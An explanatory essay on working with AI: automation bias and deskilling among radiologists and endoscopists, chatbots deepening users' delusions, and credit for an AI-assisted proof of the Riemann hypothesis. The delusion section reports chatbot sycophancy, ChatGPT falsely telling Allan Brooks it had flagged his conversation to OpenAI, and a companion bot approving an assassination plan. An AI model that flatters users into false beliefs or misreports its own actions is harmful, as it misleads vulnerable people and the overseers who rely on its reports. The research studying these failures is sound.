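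### Following the AI when it is wrong

A doctor can misjudge a case by ignoring an AI's good advice or by following its bad advice. *Automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, can lead a doctor to act on a false alarm or to overlook something because the machine did not flag it.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* describes a 2023 experiment in which radiologists read mammograms, the X-rays used to look for breast cancer, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The radiologists were right about 80% of the time when the suggestions were correct, but their accuracy fell to between 20% and 45% when the suggestions were wrong. The more experienced radiologists were also misled, though less often. Of the 100 scans, automation bias puts at risk the 10 that only the doctor would have got right. She may never notice that she disagreed with the AI, because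 she saw its answer before forming her own.

Better AI can make people less careful. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* also describes an experiment in which recruiters judged job applications with the help of AI. Those given the more accurate system read the applications less carefully and did worse than those given a deliberately imperfect one. Allan Tucker, a professor of AI quoted in the Science Media Centre's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), points to a social pressure. A doctor who overrules the AI and turns out to be wrong has to defend her decision, so agreeing may feel safer because she would not be alone in a mistake.

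Other doctors rely on AI too little. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* summarises a study of radiologists in which AI predictions did not improve average performance because the radiologists gave them too little weight. The radiologists also treated the AI's opinion as independent of their own, although both were based on much the same evidence. A blurred image can mislead both, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Telling doctors to be more sceptical of AI would therefore help some of them and harm others.

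General instruction about AI doesn't seem to be enough. Sánchez cites a trial in which physicians trained in AI literacy still followed a language model's wrong advice. He proposes that doctors form their own hypotheses before they consult the system, treat its output as one piece of evidence and investigate any disagreement. He offers no trial of this approach, but a doctor who has written down "no cancer" will at least notice if the AI disagrees. The approach also takes time, which many hospitals bought the AI to save.

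*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* recommends showing people the system's actual pattern of errors and slipping known errors into their work to see how many they catch. Planting errors would let a hospital measure how well its doctors check the AI, which it otherwise has to take on trust. A radiologist who catches 2 of 20 planted errors is not checking the AI in any useful sense.

Sánchez warns that the evidence of harm from relying on AI comes from single studies or weak designs and doesn't establish how large or lasting the harm is. Experiments that give radiologists many wrong suggestions also create a situation they would rarely meet at work. A real system that is wrong once in a hundred cases will mislead them less often, though they may also be less alert when it is wrong.

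### Letting the AI sort the cases

If doctors are poor at choosing between their own answer and the AI's, a hospital can use the AI differently. In standard Swedish breast screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, compared this with a system in which AI assigned each mammogram to one radiologist or two and helped them spot suspicious areas. They randomly assigned 105,934 women to one method or the other between April 2021 and December 2022.

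Screening can miss a cancer that comes to light before the next round, known as an interval cancer. The researchers mainly wanted to know whether the AI-supported method would lead to more interval cancers. In the table, sensitivity is the share of cancers that screening caught, and specificity is the share of women without cancer whom it cleared. The first row comes from an earlier analysis of the same trial, which Sánchez summarises.

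| | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The radiologists also had 44% less reading to do. The difference in interval cancers could be due to chance. The researchers had decided in advance to accept a rate up to 20% higher than with standard screening, and the data ruled out an increase of more than 18%. So they can say with some confidence that the new method is not much worse for interval cancers, but not that it is better.

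The rise in sensitivity is also hard to interpret. Screening with AI found about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers, those diagnosed between screenings, fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000. On these figures, most of the extra cancers would not have been found before the next screening. Some would have been found later, when they might have been harder to treat, and others might never have caused any trouble. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or unnecessary diagnoses, so it can't show how many of the extra cancers belong to each group.

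This is nonetheless the strongest evidence so far that doctors can work well with AI in ordinary practice, and the way the trial divided the work may be part of the reason. The AI directed the radiologists' attention to where a second look was most likely to help. But it both sorted the mammograms and helped with detection for every woman in the AI group, so the trial can't show how much each contributed. Radiologists with AI did better than two radiologists without it, but no group had its mammograms read by AI alone, so the trial also can't show whether they did better than the AI would have done by itself.

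A clinic can come to depend on AI even if none of its doctors has lost any skill. If the AI stopped working, every radiologist in the programme might still read mammograms as well as ever, but going back to two readers for every mammogram would mean nearly 80% more reading than with AI. A clinic that had cut its staff to match the lighter load could not do that much reading.

### Colonoscopy on the days without AI

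Whether individual doctors lose skill is harder to establish. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the percentage of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

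At the end of 2021, four Polish centres introduced AI that marks possible growths on the screen during colonoscopies. The date then determined whether the AI was on or off, so the same doctors worked with it on some days and without it on others. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) examined records from roughly three months before and after the change. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged 27.6 years of experience.

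| Period | Examinations | With at least one adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Before the AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, on days with AI | 734 | 25.3% |
| Afterwards, on days without AI | 648 | 22.4% |

The fall from 28.4% to 22.4% attracted most of the attention, but the middle row is also odd. On days with AI, the doctors found adenomas in no larger a share of patients than before they ever used it. Anyone who looked only at the months after they began using AI would have concluded that it raised detection from 22.4% to 25.3%. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that randomised trials of such systems may have made this mistake. Across 20 trials, AI raised detection by about 8 percentage points, but if using AI on some patients made the doctors worse with the others, part of that gain reflects their decline without AI rather than an improvement with it. The same problem could affect any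 experiment in which "the human alone" is someone who normally works with AI.

All of this assumes that the AI caused the fall, which this observational study cannot prove. On 1 January 2022, Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme. The centres used the free capacity to take patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by the Science Media Centre, points out that busier or more tired doctors may have found less. The patients' median age also fell from 62 to 59, and younger people have fewer adenomas, although the drop in detection remained when the researchers adjusted for age and sex.

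Chance may also have played a part. The centre with the highest initial rate, 39.7%, had the largest fall, 12.1 percentage points. An unusually good three months tends to be followed by a more ordinary three months even if nothing else changes, an effect known as regression to the mean. The doctors also did not clearly get worse on every measure. The average number of adenomas per examination fell from 0.54 to 0.43, which could be due to chance, and the number of advanced adenomas hardly changed.

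Even if the AI was responsible, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Osmani doubts that people with decades of experience could lose skill in three months, and thinks they may have changed their habits instead. Budzyń and colleagues mention an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less during a colonoscopy when AI was on. Doctors who are used to waiting for a box to appear on the screen may keep waiting for one when the AI is off.

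Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, propose a kinder version of this explanation, called skill reallocation. If the AI reliably spots growths, a doctor can sensibly spend less effort watching every frame and more exposing parts of the bowel that are hard to see. This becomes a problem only when the AI is switched off. In their published reply, the Polish researchers called their own study hypothesis-generating and asked for better trials.

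### What happened when the AI was taken away

A Norwegian trial came close to what they asked for. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study. The team counted examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more, a measure that doesn't require a laboratory to confirm what the growth is.

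| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors found more while they had the AI. Afterwards their detection rate was still a little higher than at the start, but the difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for which doctor did each examination. The experienced doctors did about the same throughout, and neither group clearly lost or gained skill.

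This contradicts the Polish result less directly than it may seem to. In Poland, the odds of finding a growth after AI were 0.69 times the odds before. For the experienced Norwegian doctors the figure was 0.93, with a confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12, which is compatible with a small loss but not with one as large as the Polish estimate. The Polish estimate is also uncertain, and the two teams counted different growths. When they were tested, the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may fade once the AI is gone. That would fit a change of habit better than a loss of skill.

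The Norwegian trial could have missed a loss of skill, because doctors near the start of their careers improve with practice. The less experienced group reached the last phase about two years after their first examination in the trial. If using AI had reduced their skill, ordinary learning could have made up for it. Some of them also did very few examinations in that phase, one only 14. Pedersen and colleagues raise the same problem about a three-year Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues, which found no decline in performance on examinations without AI. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report that doctors who had trained with AI later did better than those who had trained without it. But they compared only six doctors, so a couple of talented trainees could account for the result.

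Given these studies, a few months with such a system is unlikely to do experienced doctors lasting damage. The studies provide much less evidence about doctors who have worked with AI on every patient for ten years, or who have never worked without it.

### Losing a skill and never learning it

Outside medicine, most of the randomised experiments studied people who were still learning. Lenharo (2026), in *Is AI ruining our skills?*, describes a trial at the AI company Anthropic in which 52 software engineers did a basic coding task. All of them could search the web, and half also had an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards about what they had learned, the group with AI averaged 50% and the group without it 67%. The AI group did especially badly on questions that asked them to find errors in code, the skill they would need to check an assistant's work.

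*Effects of generative artificial intelligence on cognitive effort and task performance* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites randomised trials in which students did better with AI tools and then worse once the tools were gone. It also cites a study in which the effect depended on how students used the AI. Those who discussed the subject with it and asked for explanations learned more, and those who asked for answers learned less.

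None of this shows that people forget what they already know, but a study of accountants, also described by Lenharo, does. The accountants had used automated software that did not use AI for more than a decade, and when it was taken away, they could no longer do several routine tasks. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, cockpit automation has left pilots' manual skills largely intact but weakened their ability to keep track of the situation, diagnose failures and decide what to do next. By contrast, two reviews, covering 79 and 54 classroom studies, found that pupils who used calculators became better at mathematics. But pupils using a calculator still have to decide what to calculate, whereas a chatbot will make that decision too if asked.

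### Dependence and the doctor's mind

Skill loss is evidence that a doctor depended on the AI, but not that the AI had become part of the doctor's mind. The removal criterion, by which an extender's benefit disappears when the extender is removed, seems to suggest the stronger conclusion. But Rupert, who thinks that tools support thinking from outside, would readily accept that doctors can depend on them.

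The absence of skill loss doesn't count against the extended mind thesis either. A Tetris player who loses the button that rotates the shapes can still rotate them in her head, as slowly as before. That doesn't show that the button wasn't part of her thinking while she used it.

The Polish figures do not fit the definition of an extender very well, because an extender has to provide a benefit. Once the AI was in use, the doctors did worse without it than with it, but before it arrived they had done at least as well as they later did with it. If the AI caused this, the doctors came to depend on it without getting any better, which is worse than any of the arrangements Hernández-Orallo and Vold describe.

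An individual doctor would have had trouble noticing the decline. The 19 doctors did about 34 examinations each without AI in the second period. At the old rate, an average doctor would have found adenomas in about ten of those patients, and at the new rate in about eight. Nobody can distinguish a difference of two patients in three months from bad luck. Only someone who pools the records can see the change, so it is hard to blame a doctor for a decline she could not detect. It is easier to blame a hospital that had the records and never checked them.

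Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals measure performance with and without AI separately, and schedule regular periods of work or simulation with the AI switched off. Simulation is easier to defend because, if the AI does improve detection, switching it off during real work exposes patients to a slightly higher risk of a missed finding for the sake of the doctor's training.

Not every skill is worth the trouble of maintaining. Nabil Chehade, a surgeon quoted by Tanner, used to worry that younger colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open an abdomen when something went wrong. Fifteen or twenty years later, he says they no longer need to, because they can deal with many of those complications without open surgery. Doctors may also stop needing to detect adenomas themselves if the AI becomes good enough to work alone. But as long as hospitals,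 and in some places the law, expect doctors to catch the AI's mistakes, they need to be able to find what it has missed, which takes the same skill as working without it.

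## Conversations with chatbots that strengthen delusions

In 2025, Allan Brooks, a business owner and father of three from Toronto, came to believe over three weeks of conversation with ChatGPT that he had discovered a mathematical framework with impossible powers and that the fate of the world depended on what he did next. He had no check like the biopsy that can show a doctor that she and her AI were both wrong. Until then he had used ChatGPT for things like recipes and financial advice. Futurism reports that the conversation lasted 300 hours. According to DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens*, which reprints a New York Times investigation, Brooks wrote 90,000 words and ChatGPT produced more than a million.

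Brooks began to doubt the discovery when he told people about it and nobody responded. The public radio station WAER (2026) reports that he then took ChatGPT's claims to a rival chatbot, Google's Gemini, which eventually told him they were impossible. When he confronted ChatGPT, it conceded that none of it was real. Brooks, who says he had no history of mental illness, was badly shaken and went into therapy. Fortune (2025) reports that Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI, later read the whole exchange and found that ChatGPT had repeatedly and falsely told Brooks it had flagged the conversation to OpenAI. Brooks therefore had some reason to think a person would look into it.

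Psychiatrists usually define a delusion as a fixed belief that does not change despite contrary evidence. Brooks gave up his belief once he had such evidence, so it is debatable whether it was a delusion in the strict sense. Most research on chatbots uses the word more loosely, for apparent belief in something impossible or wildly implausible. The press often calls these cases "AI psychosis", which is not a recognised diagnosis. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) says that they typically develop slowly from innocuous everyday use, and stresses that nobody has yet established a causal link.

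### How agreement becomes confirmation

Chatbots seem to strengthen delusions through a loop. A user states a belief, and the chatbot treats it as true and adds reasons, details and next steps. The user didn't write these additions, so they look like confirmation from someone else. The language model receives the earlier messages each time it composes a reply, so its next reply starts from the expanded belief. A memory feature can also carry notes into later conversations.

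The second step depends on *sycophancy*, the tendency of chatbots to agree with their users and flatter them. It arises partly because companies train chatbots on people's ratings, and people often give high ratings to replies that agree with them. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI*, a review of the research, summarises a 2026 study in *Science* that found sycophancy common across the leading models. The flattery made people trust and depend on the models more, and made them less willing to repair quarrels with other people.

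Suppose a woman suspects that a colleague is reading her private messages. She puts the odds at 1 to 9, a probability of 10%. She mentions her suspicion to a chatbot, which replies that it makes sense and lists signs to look for. She treats this agreement as doubling the odds, to 2 to 9. Three more similar exchanges raise the odds to 4 to 9, 8 to 9 and then 16 to 9. She now thinks it 64% likely that her colleague is reading her messages, although nobody has checked her phone.

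Her arithmetic is correct, but doubling the odds each time would be right only if the chatbot were twice as likely to agree when the colleague was guilty. Under Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities, evidence multiplies the odds by the ratio of how likely the evidence would be if the belief were true to how likely it would be if the belief were false. If the chatbot would have agreed either way, the ratio is 1, and the odds should stay at 1 to 9 however many times it agreed. Even if it agreed with 90% of true suspicions and 80% of false ones, four agreements would justify raising the probability only from 10% to about 15%, and less if the later replies just repeated the earlier ones.

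*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) simulates a user who reasons perfectly but wrongly assumes that the chatbot is always honest. She starts undecided between a true and a false hypothesis and states an opinion in each of 100 rounds. The bot has two pieces of evidence and reports one, but in some rounds it instead reports whatever would best support the opinion she just stated, true or not. Because she takes every report as honest, each one shifts her odds by a factor of 1.5, and twelve more reports on one side than on the other make her over 99% sure. When the bot flattered her in every round, she became 99% sure of the false hypothesis in half of the simulated conversations. This almost never happened when the bot never flattered her, but flattery in one round out of ten measurably raised the rate.

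Chandra and colleagues then tried two remedies. Restricting the bot to true statements helped, but it could still choose which truths to report. Warning the user also helped, though a bot that flattered her in 10% to 50% of rounds still misled her more often than an honest one. Above that level the flattery was obvious enough for her to discount it, so moderate flattery may be harder to guard against than heavy flattery. Brooks suspected at some point that ChatGPT was flattering him, but carried on. The simulation shows that the loop can work on a user who is neither ill nor careless, but it can't show how often real people are misled, because its numbers are arbitrary and nobody reasons like its simulated user.

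### An experiment with sad and happy faces

Researchers cannot ethically give people delusions to find out whether a chatbot makes the delusions worse. Glickman and Sharot (2024) used a harmless bias instead in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*. They showed 50 people sets of 12 faces for half a second and asked whether each set was, on average, more sad or more happy. Exactly half the sets were more sad, but people chose "more sad" for 53% of them. The researchers trained an image-recognition AI on these answers, and it chose "more sad" for 65% of new sets.

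A new group of 50 people, who showed no overall bias at the start (49.9%), then judged 300 sets with the AI. They gave an answer, saw the AI's answer and could change their own. They switched in about a third of the cases where the AI disagreed, which might just be automation bias. But they also learned the AI's bias and applied it in their first answers, which they gave before seeing the AI's answer for that set. "More sad" rose from 51% of first answers in the first block of trials to 61% in the last.

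The AI exaggerated the original bias because people's answers were inconsistent. When it was trained on correct labels, it was 96% accurate and had almost no bias. When the researchers trained it on random labels, 53% of which were "more sad", it called every set more sad. The labels had no other pattern to learn, so always giving the more common answer was the best way to predict them.

The bias did not grow when people replaced the AI in the chain. Participants who saw the AI's answers but thought a person had given them became more biased, though less so than participants who knew the answers came from an AI. Glickman and Sharot also found that an accurate AI improved people's judgements.

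Each stage of the loop in this experiment used different people, and the AI did not adapt to whoever was using it. Nobody had their own opinion repeated back to them with additions, as Brooks did. The result is good evidence that people pick up an AI's bias over repeated use, but it doesn't show what happens when the AI also adapts to their biases.

### What the chat logs contain

In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) studied 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 users who had reported harm, many of them members of a support group. They classified the messages with a language model and checked a sample by hand, agreeing with the model 78% of the time. About 15.5% of the users' messages showed delusional thinking. The chatbots implied that they were sentient in 21.2% of their messages and attributed grand significance to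 the user or the user's ideas in 37.5%. Because the study included only people who had already reported harm, these rates don't measure how common such conversations are.

Conversations lasted more than twice as long after either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest. Some users also worked hard to keep "their" chatbot from one conversation to the next. One asked it for a ritual message that would preserve its personality and pasted the message into new conversations, a manual equivalent of a memory feature.

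*The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) used logs from 19 users to test whether chatbots influenced users' delusions or merely echoed people who were becoming deluded anyway. Its statistical model uses earlier delusional messages to predict whether the next message will endorse a delusion. The model fitted the logs much better when it included an influence of the chatbot on the user. The table converts the estimates from this version into multiples of the odds.

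| Earlier delusional messages | Average effect on the odds of another | Turns until half the effect of one message fades |
|---|---|---|
| From the chatbot, on the chatbot | × 3.0 | 2.5 |
| From the user, on the user | × 1.5 | 2.4 |
| From the chatbot, on the user | × 1.5 | 0.8 |
| From the user, on the chatbot | × 1.3 | 0.5 |

A delusional message from the user had by far the strongest immediate effect on the chatbot, but the effect faded almost at once, so its average was the lowest. The chatbot's own earlier messages did most to keep the delusion going. This suggests that chatbots sustain delusions both by echoing the user and by staying consistent with what they have already written, including their mistakes.

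Mehta and colleagues are cautious about claiming causation. Their method shows that one thing regularly precedes and predicts another, but something outside the conversation, such as several nights without sleep, could be causing both. A conversation that stays on one subject might also make the chatbot's influence on itself look stronger than it is.

### Whose delusion is it?

In December 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail told his companion chatbot, Sarai, that he was an assassin and planned to kill Queen Elizabeth II. The chatbot replied that the plan was wise and that he was well trained. On Christmas Day he climbed into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow, and police arrested him. Doctors later found that he was suffering from psychosis, a loss of contact with reality.

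Osler (2025), in *Hallucinating with AI*, argues that Chail's delusion was distributed between him and his chatbot, Sarai. She starts from the extended mind thesis, but in her version a tool can be part of someone's thinking to a greater or lesser degree, depending on how easy it is to reach, how long they have used it, how much they trust it and how closely it fits them. Sarai was on Chail's phone, he talked to it for weeks, he relied on its answers and it based them on what he had told it. He used it to store his plan, as he might have done with a diary, and also to work out whether he was ready and when to act.

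Sarai approved of Chail's plan, which a diary could not have done. Osler points out that people check what is real by finding out whether others perceive it too. For example, someone who hears a ringing noise asks whoever is in the room. Sarai seemed to be another person who shared Chail's world, but it had only his description of that world to go on. Osler thinks chatbots are unusually good at sustaining delusions because they serve as both a tool and company. She also speculates that this double role may help explain why Chail acted on his delusions, since people with delusions often don't.

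A simpler view is that the illness is in the person and the chatbot only triggers it or makes it worse. Osler herself has since helped set out some of the arguments for this view. Nielsen and Osler (2026) point out in *Rethinking AI Psychosis* that if chatbots could cause psychosis in people with no vulnerability, we might expect far more cases, given how many people use them. People who are already becoming unwell may also be the ones who seek out very long conversations. Delusions have also always drawn on the technology of the day. James Tilly Matthews, a patient described in 1810, believed that a machine called an "air loom" was influencing him.

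Nobody would say that the loom shared in his delusion, but unlike a chatbot, it never answered him. The arguments about vulnerability don't refute Osler's earlier paper either, because they concern what causes a delusion, and Osler was asking where it takes place. Although Chail was ill, part of his planning could still have happened in the chatbot. To choose between the two views, we need evidence that only one of them explains. The feedback in the chat logs isn't enough, because a flattering friend could have the same effect without being part of the person's mind.

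Brooks's case fits the simpler view slightly better. His belief collapsed when Gemini contradicted it, even though ChatGPT was still available to support it, and ChatGPT dropped the story when he confronted it. If ChatGPT held part of a shared belief, it held that part very weakly. But the simpler view also has to account for the loop. The word "trigger" suggests that the chatbot matters only at the start, but judging by the logs, it seems to matter for as long as the conversation lasts. Osler says that much of her argument survives even for readers who reject the idea of distributed thinking, and the chatbot's continuing influence is probably the part that survives.

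### Changing the chatbot

Someone in Brooks's position will find it hard to correct the process, because he judges each reply in light of earlier ones, but the developer can change the model for everyone. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes OpenAI admitting that an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, had made it noticeably more sycophantic, to the point of "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions". In August 2025 OpenAI announced changes to help ChatGPT detect signs of distress. It also made the next model, GPT-5, less agreeable. Users complained that it was cold and, according to Nielsen and Osler, OpenAI made it friendlier again within weeks. Another company, Character.AI, stopped offering open-ended role-play to under-18s.

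In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) measured how much the models have changed. They took 589 excerpts from real conversations with 18 harmed users, gave each model the transcript up to one of the user's messages, and had another AI judge the reply. The table shows how often two OpenAI models displayed the behaviour being tested.

| Behaviour | GPT-4o | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Delusional content, such as endorsing the user's belief | 50.3% | 15.6% |
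| Flattery | 35.5% | about 21% |
| Claims of a bond with the user | 36.0% | 11.1% |
| Helping or encouraging harm | 6.7% | under 1% |

This is a large improvement, though GPT-5.4 still produced delusional content in roughly one reply in six. Newer models were not always better. GPT-4o did worse than its predecessor GPT-4 Turbo, which scored 32.3% for delusional content, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 64.1%, higher than a smaller model in the same family. The figure for the original transcripts was 86.2%, but that is a poor baseline because the researchers had selected those passages for bad behaviour.

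Models responded less safely in longer conversations. When the researchers put another 350 earlier messages before the same passages, the rate at which a model failed to discourage self-harm after a user expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. Safety tests with short conversations will therefore make a model look safer than it is for the people who talk to it most. *DelusionEval* also left out memory features, so its results don't show whether notes carried over from earlier conversations undo some of the improvement.

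The test is also limited because each model continued a conversation that another chatbot had conducted, and its own replies never became part of what followed. The strongest influence in Mehta and colleagues' analysis was that of a chatbot's earlier messages on its later ones, but in this test the other chatbot had written all the earlier messages. If GPT-5.4 had conducted the whole conversation, the conversation might never have gone that far, or GPT-5.4 might have gone wrong in its own way over several hundred replies.

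A reviewer who reads one reply at a time can easily miss this kind of fault. In the example of the suspicious woman, each of the four replies is something a sympathetic friend might say, and none takes her from 10% to 64% on its own. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) makes the same point about psychosis, noting that every reply may look benign while the conversation as a whole shows someone getting worse. Single replies can also be hard to classify. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of GPT-4o and GPT-5, one rater noted that GPT-5 consistently challenged false claims but often began with a short remark that seemed to validate them. A user may remember only that remark and not the challenge that followed.

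One safeguard is for a chatbot to adjust its replies according to how much delusion-related language the user is currently producing. *AI Psychosis* (2026) reports that this made escalation substantially weaker. But it would require software to monitor private conversations for signs of illness, and the software would sometimes mistake religion, fiction or a joke for a delusion. Mehta and colleagues say that their classifier is not accurate enough for diagnosis or automatic enforcement. A less intrusive safeguard would be to have a second model, which had not seen the earlier replies, assess the user's claim from time to time. Brooks got much the same check when he opened Gemini on his own initiative.

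### What courts have decided

In 2023 an English judge sentenced Chail for treason after hearing evidence about his psychosis and his conversations with the chatbot Sarai. The case settled his criminal responsibility but did not decide whether the company behind Sarai was liable for anything.

Most claims against companies have come from the United States. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued over the death of her 14-year-old son, who had talked intensively with a chatbot. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the claims go ahead and declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the chatbot had caused the death.

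Many other suits make allegations that no court has tested at trial. Lawyers filed seven against OpenAI in November 2025. Tech Justice Law, which represents plaintiffs, announced three more in October 2026, including one over the death of a 15-year-old. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* reports that a Californian with bipolar disorder alleges that ChatGPT worsened his delusions. Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* describes a suit alleging that ChatGPT fed a woman's delusions about her husband and then helped her plan to kill him. CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* covers a plaintiff who alleges that ChatGPT broke California law by advising him on treatment. His claim depends on what the chatbot was allowed to do as well as on what it caused.

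Causation will be hard to prove in most of these cases. A plaintiff usually has to show that the harm would probably not have happened without the defendant's fault, and statistics from 19 other people's chat logs can't establish that about one person. The simpler view of delusions places the illness in the user, but that wouldn't necessarily protect the companies. In many common-law countries, someone who negligently injures an unusually vulnerable person is liable for the whole injury, even if a less vulnerable person would have been hurt less, so a company that worsened an existing illness could still have to pay for the result.

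Blame also depends on who could have known what was happening. A user who is losing touch with reality may not recognize it, and his family may never see the conversation. The company holds the full record, and since 2025 OpenAI has publicly acknowledged that its model could reinforce people's doubts and anger. But the company may not have read a particular conversation, and ChatGPT falsely told Brooks that it had alerted OpenAI to his.

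## The proof of the Riemann hypothesis: who gets the credit?

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's AI model, Claude. One expert quoted in *Transformation*, Quanta Magazine's column on mathematics and AI, says that Alpöge's description of the argument "reads like it was written by an insane person". Allan Brooks had also been sure that he had made a great mathematical discovery with a chatbot, but he was mistaken. Alpöge's proof was correct, and he released it in a form that a computer could check.

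In 1859, Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis, which concerns how evenly the prime numbers are spread. There are 78,498 primes below a million, and a standard formula gives 78,628, which is 130 too many. Riemann studied a function, now called the zeta function, whose zeros (the inputs at which it equals zero) determine how large such errors can get. He conjectured that all the zeros that matter lie on one line. If so, the error for primes up to x is always less than √x × ln x ÷ 8π once x is above about 2,700. For a million, that limit is 550. Mathematicians had believed the hypothesis for decades but could not prove it.

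### How Alpöge and Claude found the proof

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the timeline in Alpöge's announcement runs from 6 October to 16 November 2026. It begins with OpenAI's release of hundreds of AI-generated papers, in which Alpöge recognised a weaker form of an argument that Sergei Stepanov had used in 1969 on a simpler relative of Riemann's problem.

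Stepanov wanted to show that certain equations have few solutions in a finite number system. He built a polynomial that equals zero several times over at every solution, as (x − 3)² does twice at x = 3. A polynomial of degree 1,200 has at most 1,200 zeros, counting repeats, so if each solution accounts for ten of them, there are at most 120 solutions. These repeats, known as multiplicity, tighten the limit. Stepanov produced them by differentiating his polynomial, but nobody can differentiate a whole number, so it was hard to see how the method could apply to ordinary primes.

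By his own account, Alpöge combined two ideas in a simplified version of the problem and steered the work towards a setting where the same tricks might succeed. That led him and Claude to imitate multiplicity with a chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. Claude suggested using about √X links for a sum over primes up to X, which means about a thousand links when X is a million. Alpöge thought this suggestion alone would astonish other mathematicians. He wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line" and that he had little mastery of some of the mathematics in the later steps, and he announced the proof before he understood all of it.

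Nearly all the evidence about who did what comes from Alpöge, and Claude compiled the timeline for him. He gives away credit he could have kept, which makes him more believable, but he works for the company that sells Claude.

*Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!* (Marcus, 2026) argues that current AI could not have found the proof without Alpöge. Some evidence for this comes from the previous August, when Anthropic described a research version of Claude's failed attempt at the hypothesis. Claude did find a new result about the zeta function, offered to write a paper and recommended that a human number theorist validate the findings. Alpöge was one of the two people who examined them. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* reported that people had contributed little to the August work beyond encouragement. So Claude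 failed in August without expert guidance and succeeded in November with it. This isn't a fair comparison, because OpenAI's October papers did not exist in August and the model may have improved in between.

Alpöge could hardly have proved the hypothesis without Claude either. As a student, he had planned to wait decades before working on it. In the notation from the first section, the pair were close to A[E], a person whom an AI extends, until the last few weeks, when Claude often led.

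### Checking 17 million lines

Alpöge and Claude also had a version of the argument in ordinary mathematical English. It was more than 250,000 pages long, and Alpöge thought it would be wrong to publish something nobody could read. He released only the version in Lean, a programming language for proofs. A small program called the kernel goes through a Lean proof and rejects any step that doesn't follow from the steps before it.

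A valid Lean proof can still prove the wrong thing if someone mistranslated the theorem. The Riemann hypothesis already had a formal statement in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, added by a project that Loeffler and Stoll describe in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025). According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), experts had carefully vetted that statement, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same result. The communities certified the proof as correct the day after its release.

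Individual mathematicians published their own checks. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that all 175,187 files compiled and that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. An independently written kernel, nanoda, then checked the 1,484,729 declarations behind those theorems and found no errors. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, gives nanoda's running time as just under 28 minutes. Two of the other checkers have been mathematically proven to never accept a false proof.

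Rubinstein and Sutherland both ran their checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The agent only operated the checkers, and their results don't depend on who starts them, so Claude was not judging its own work. Rubinstein also published his scripts so that other people can repeat the checks without Claude.

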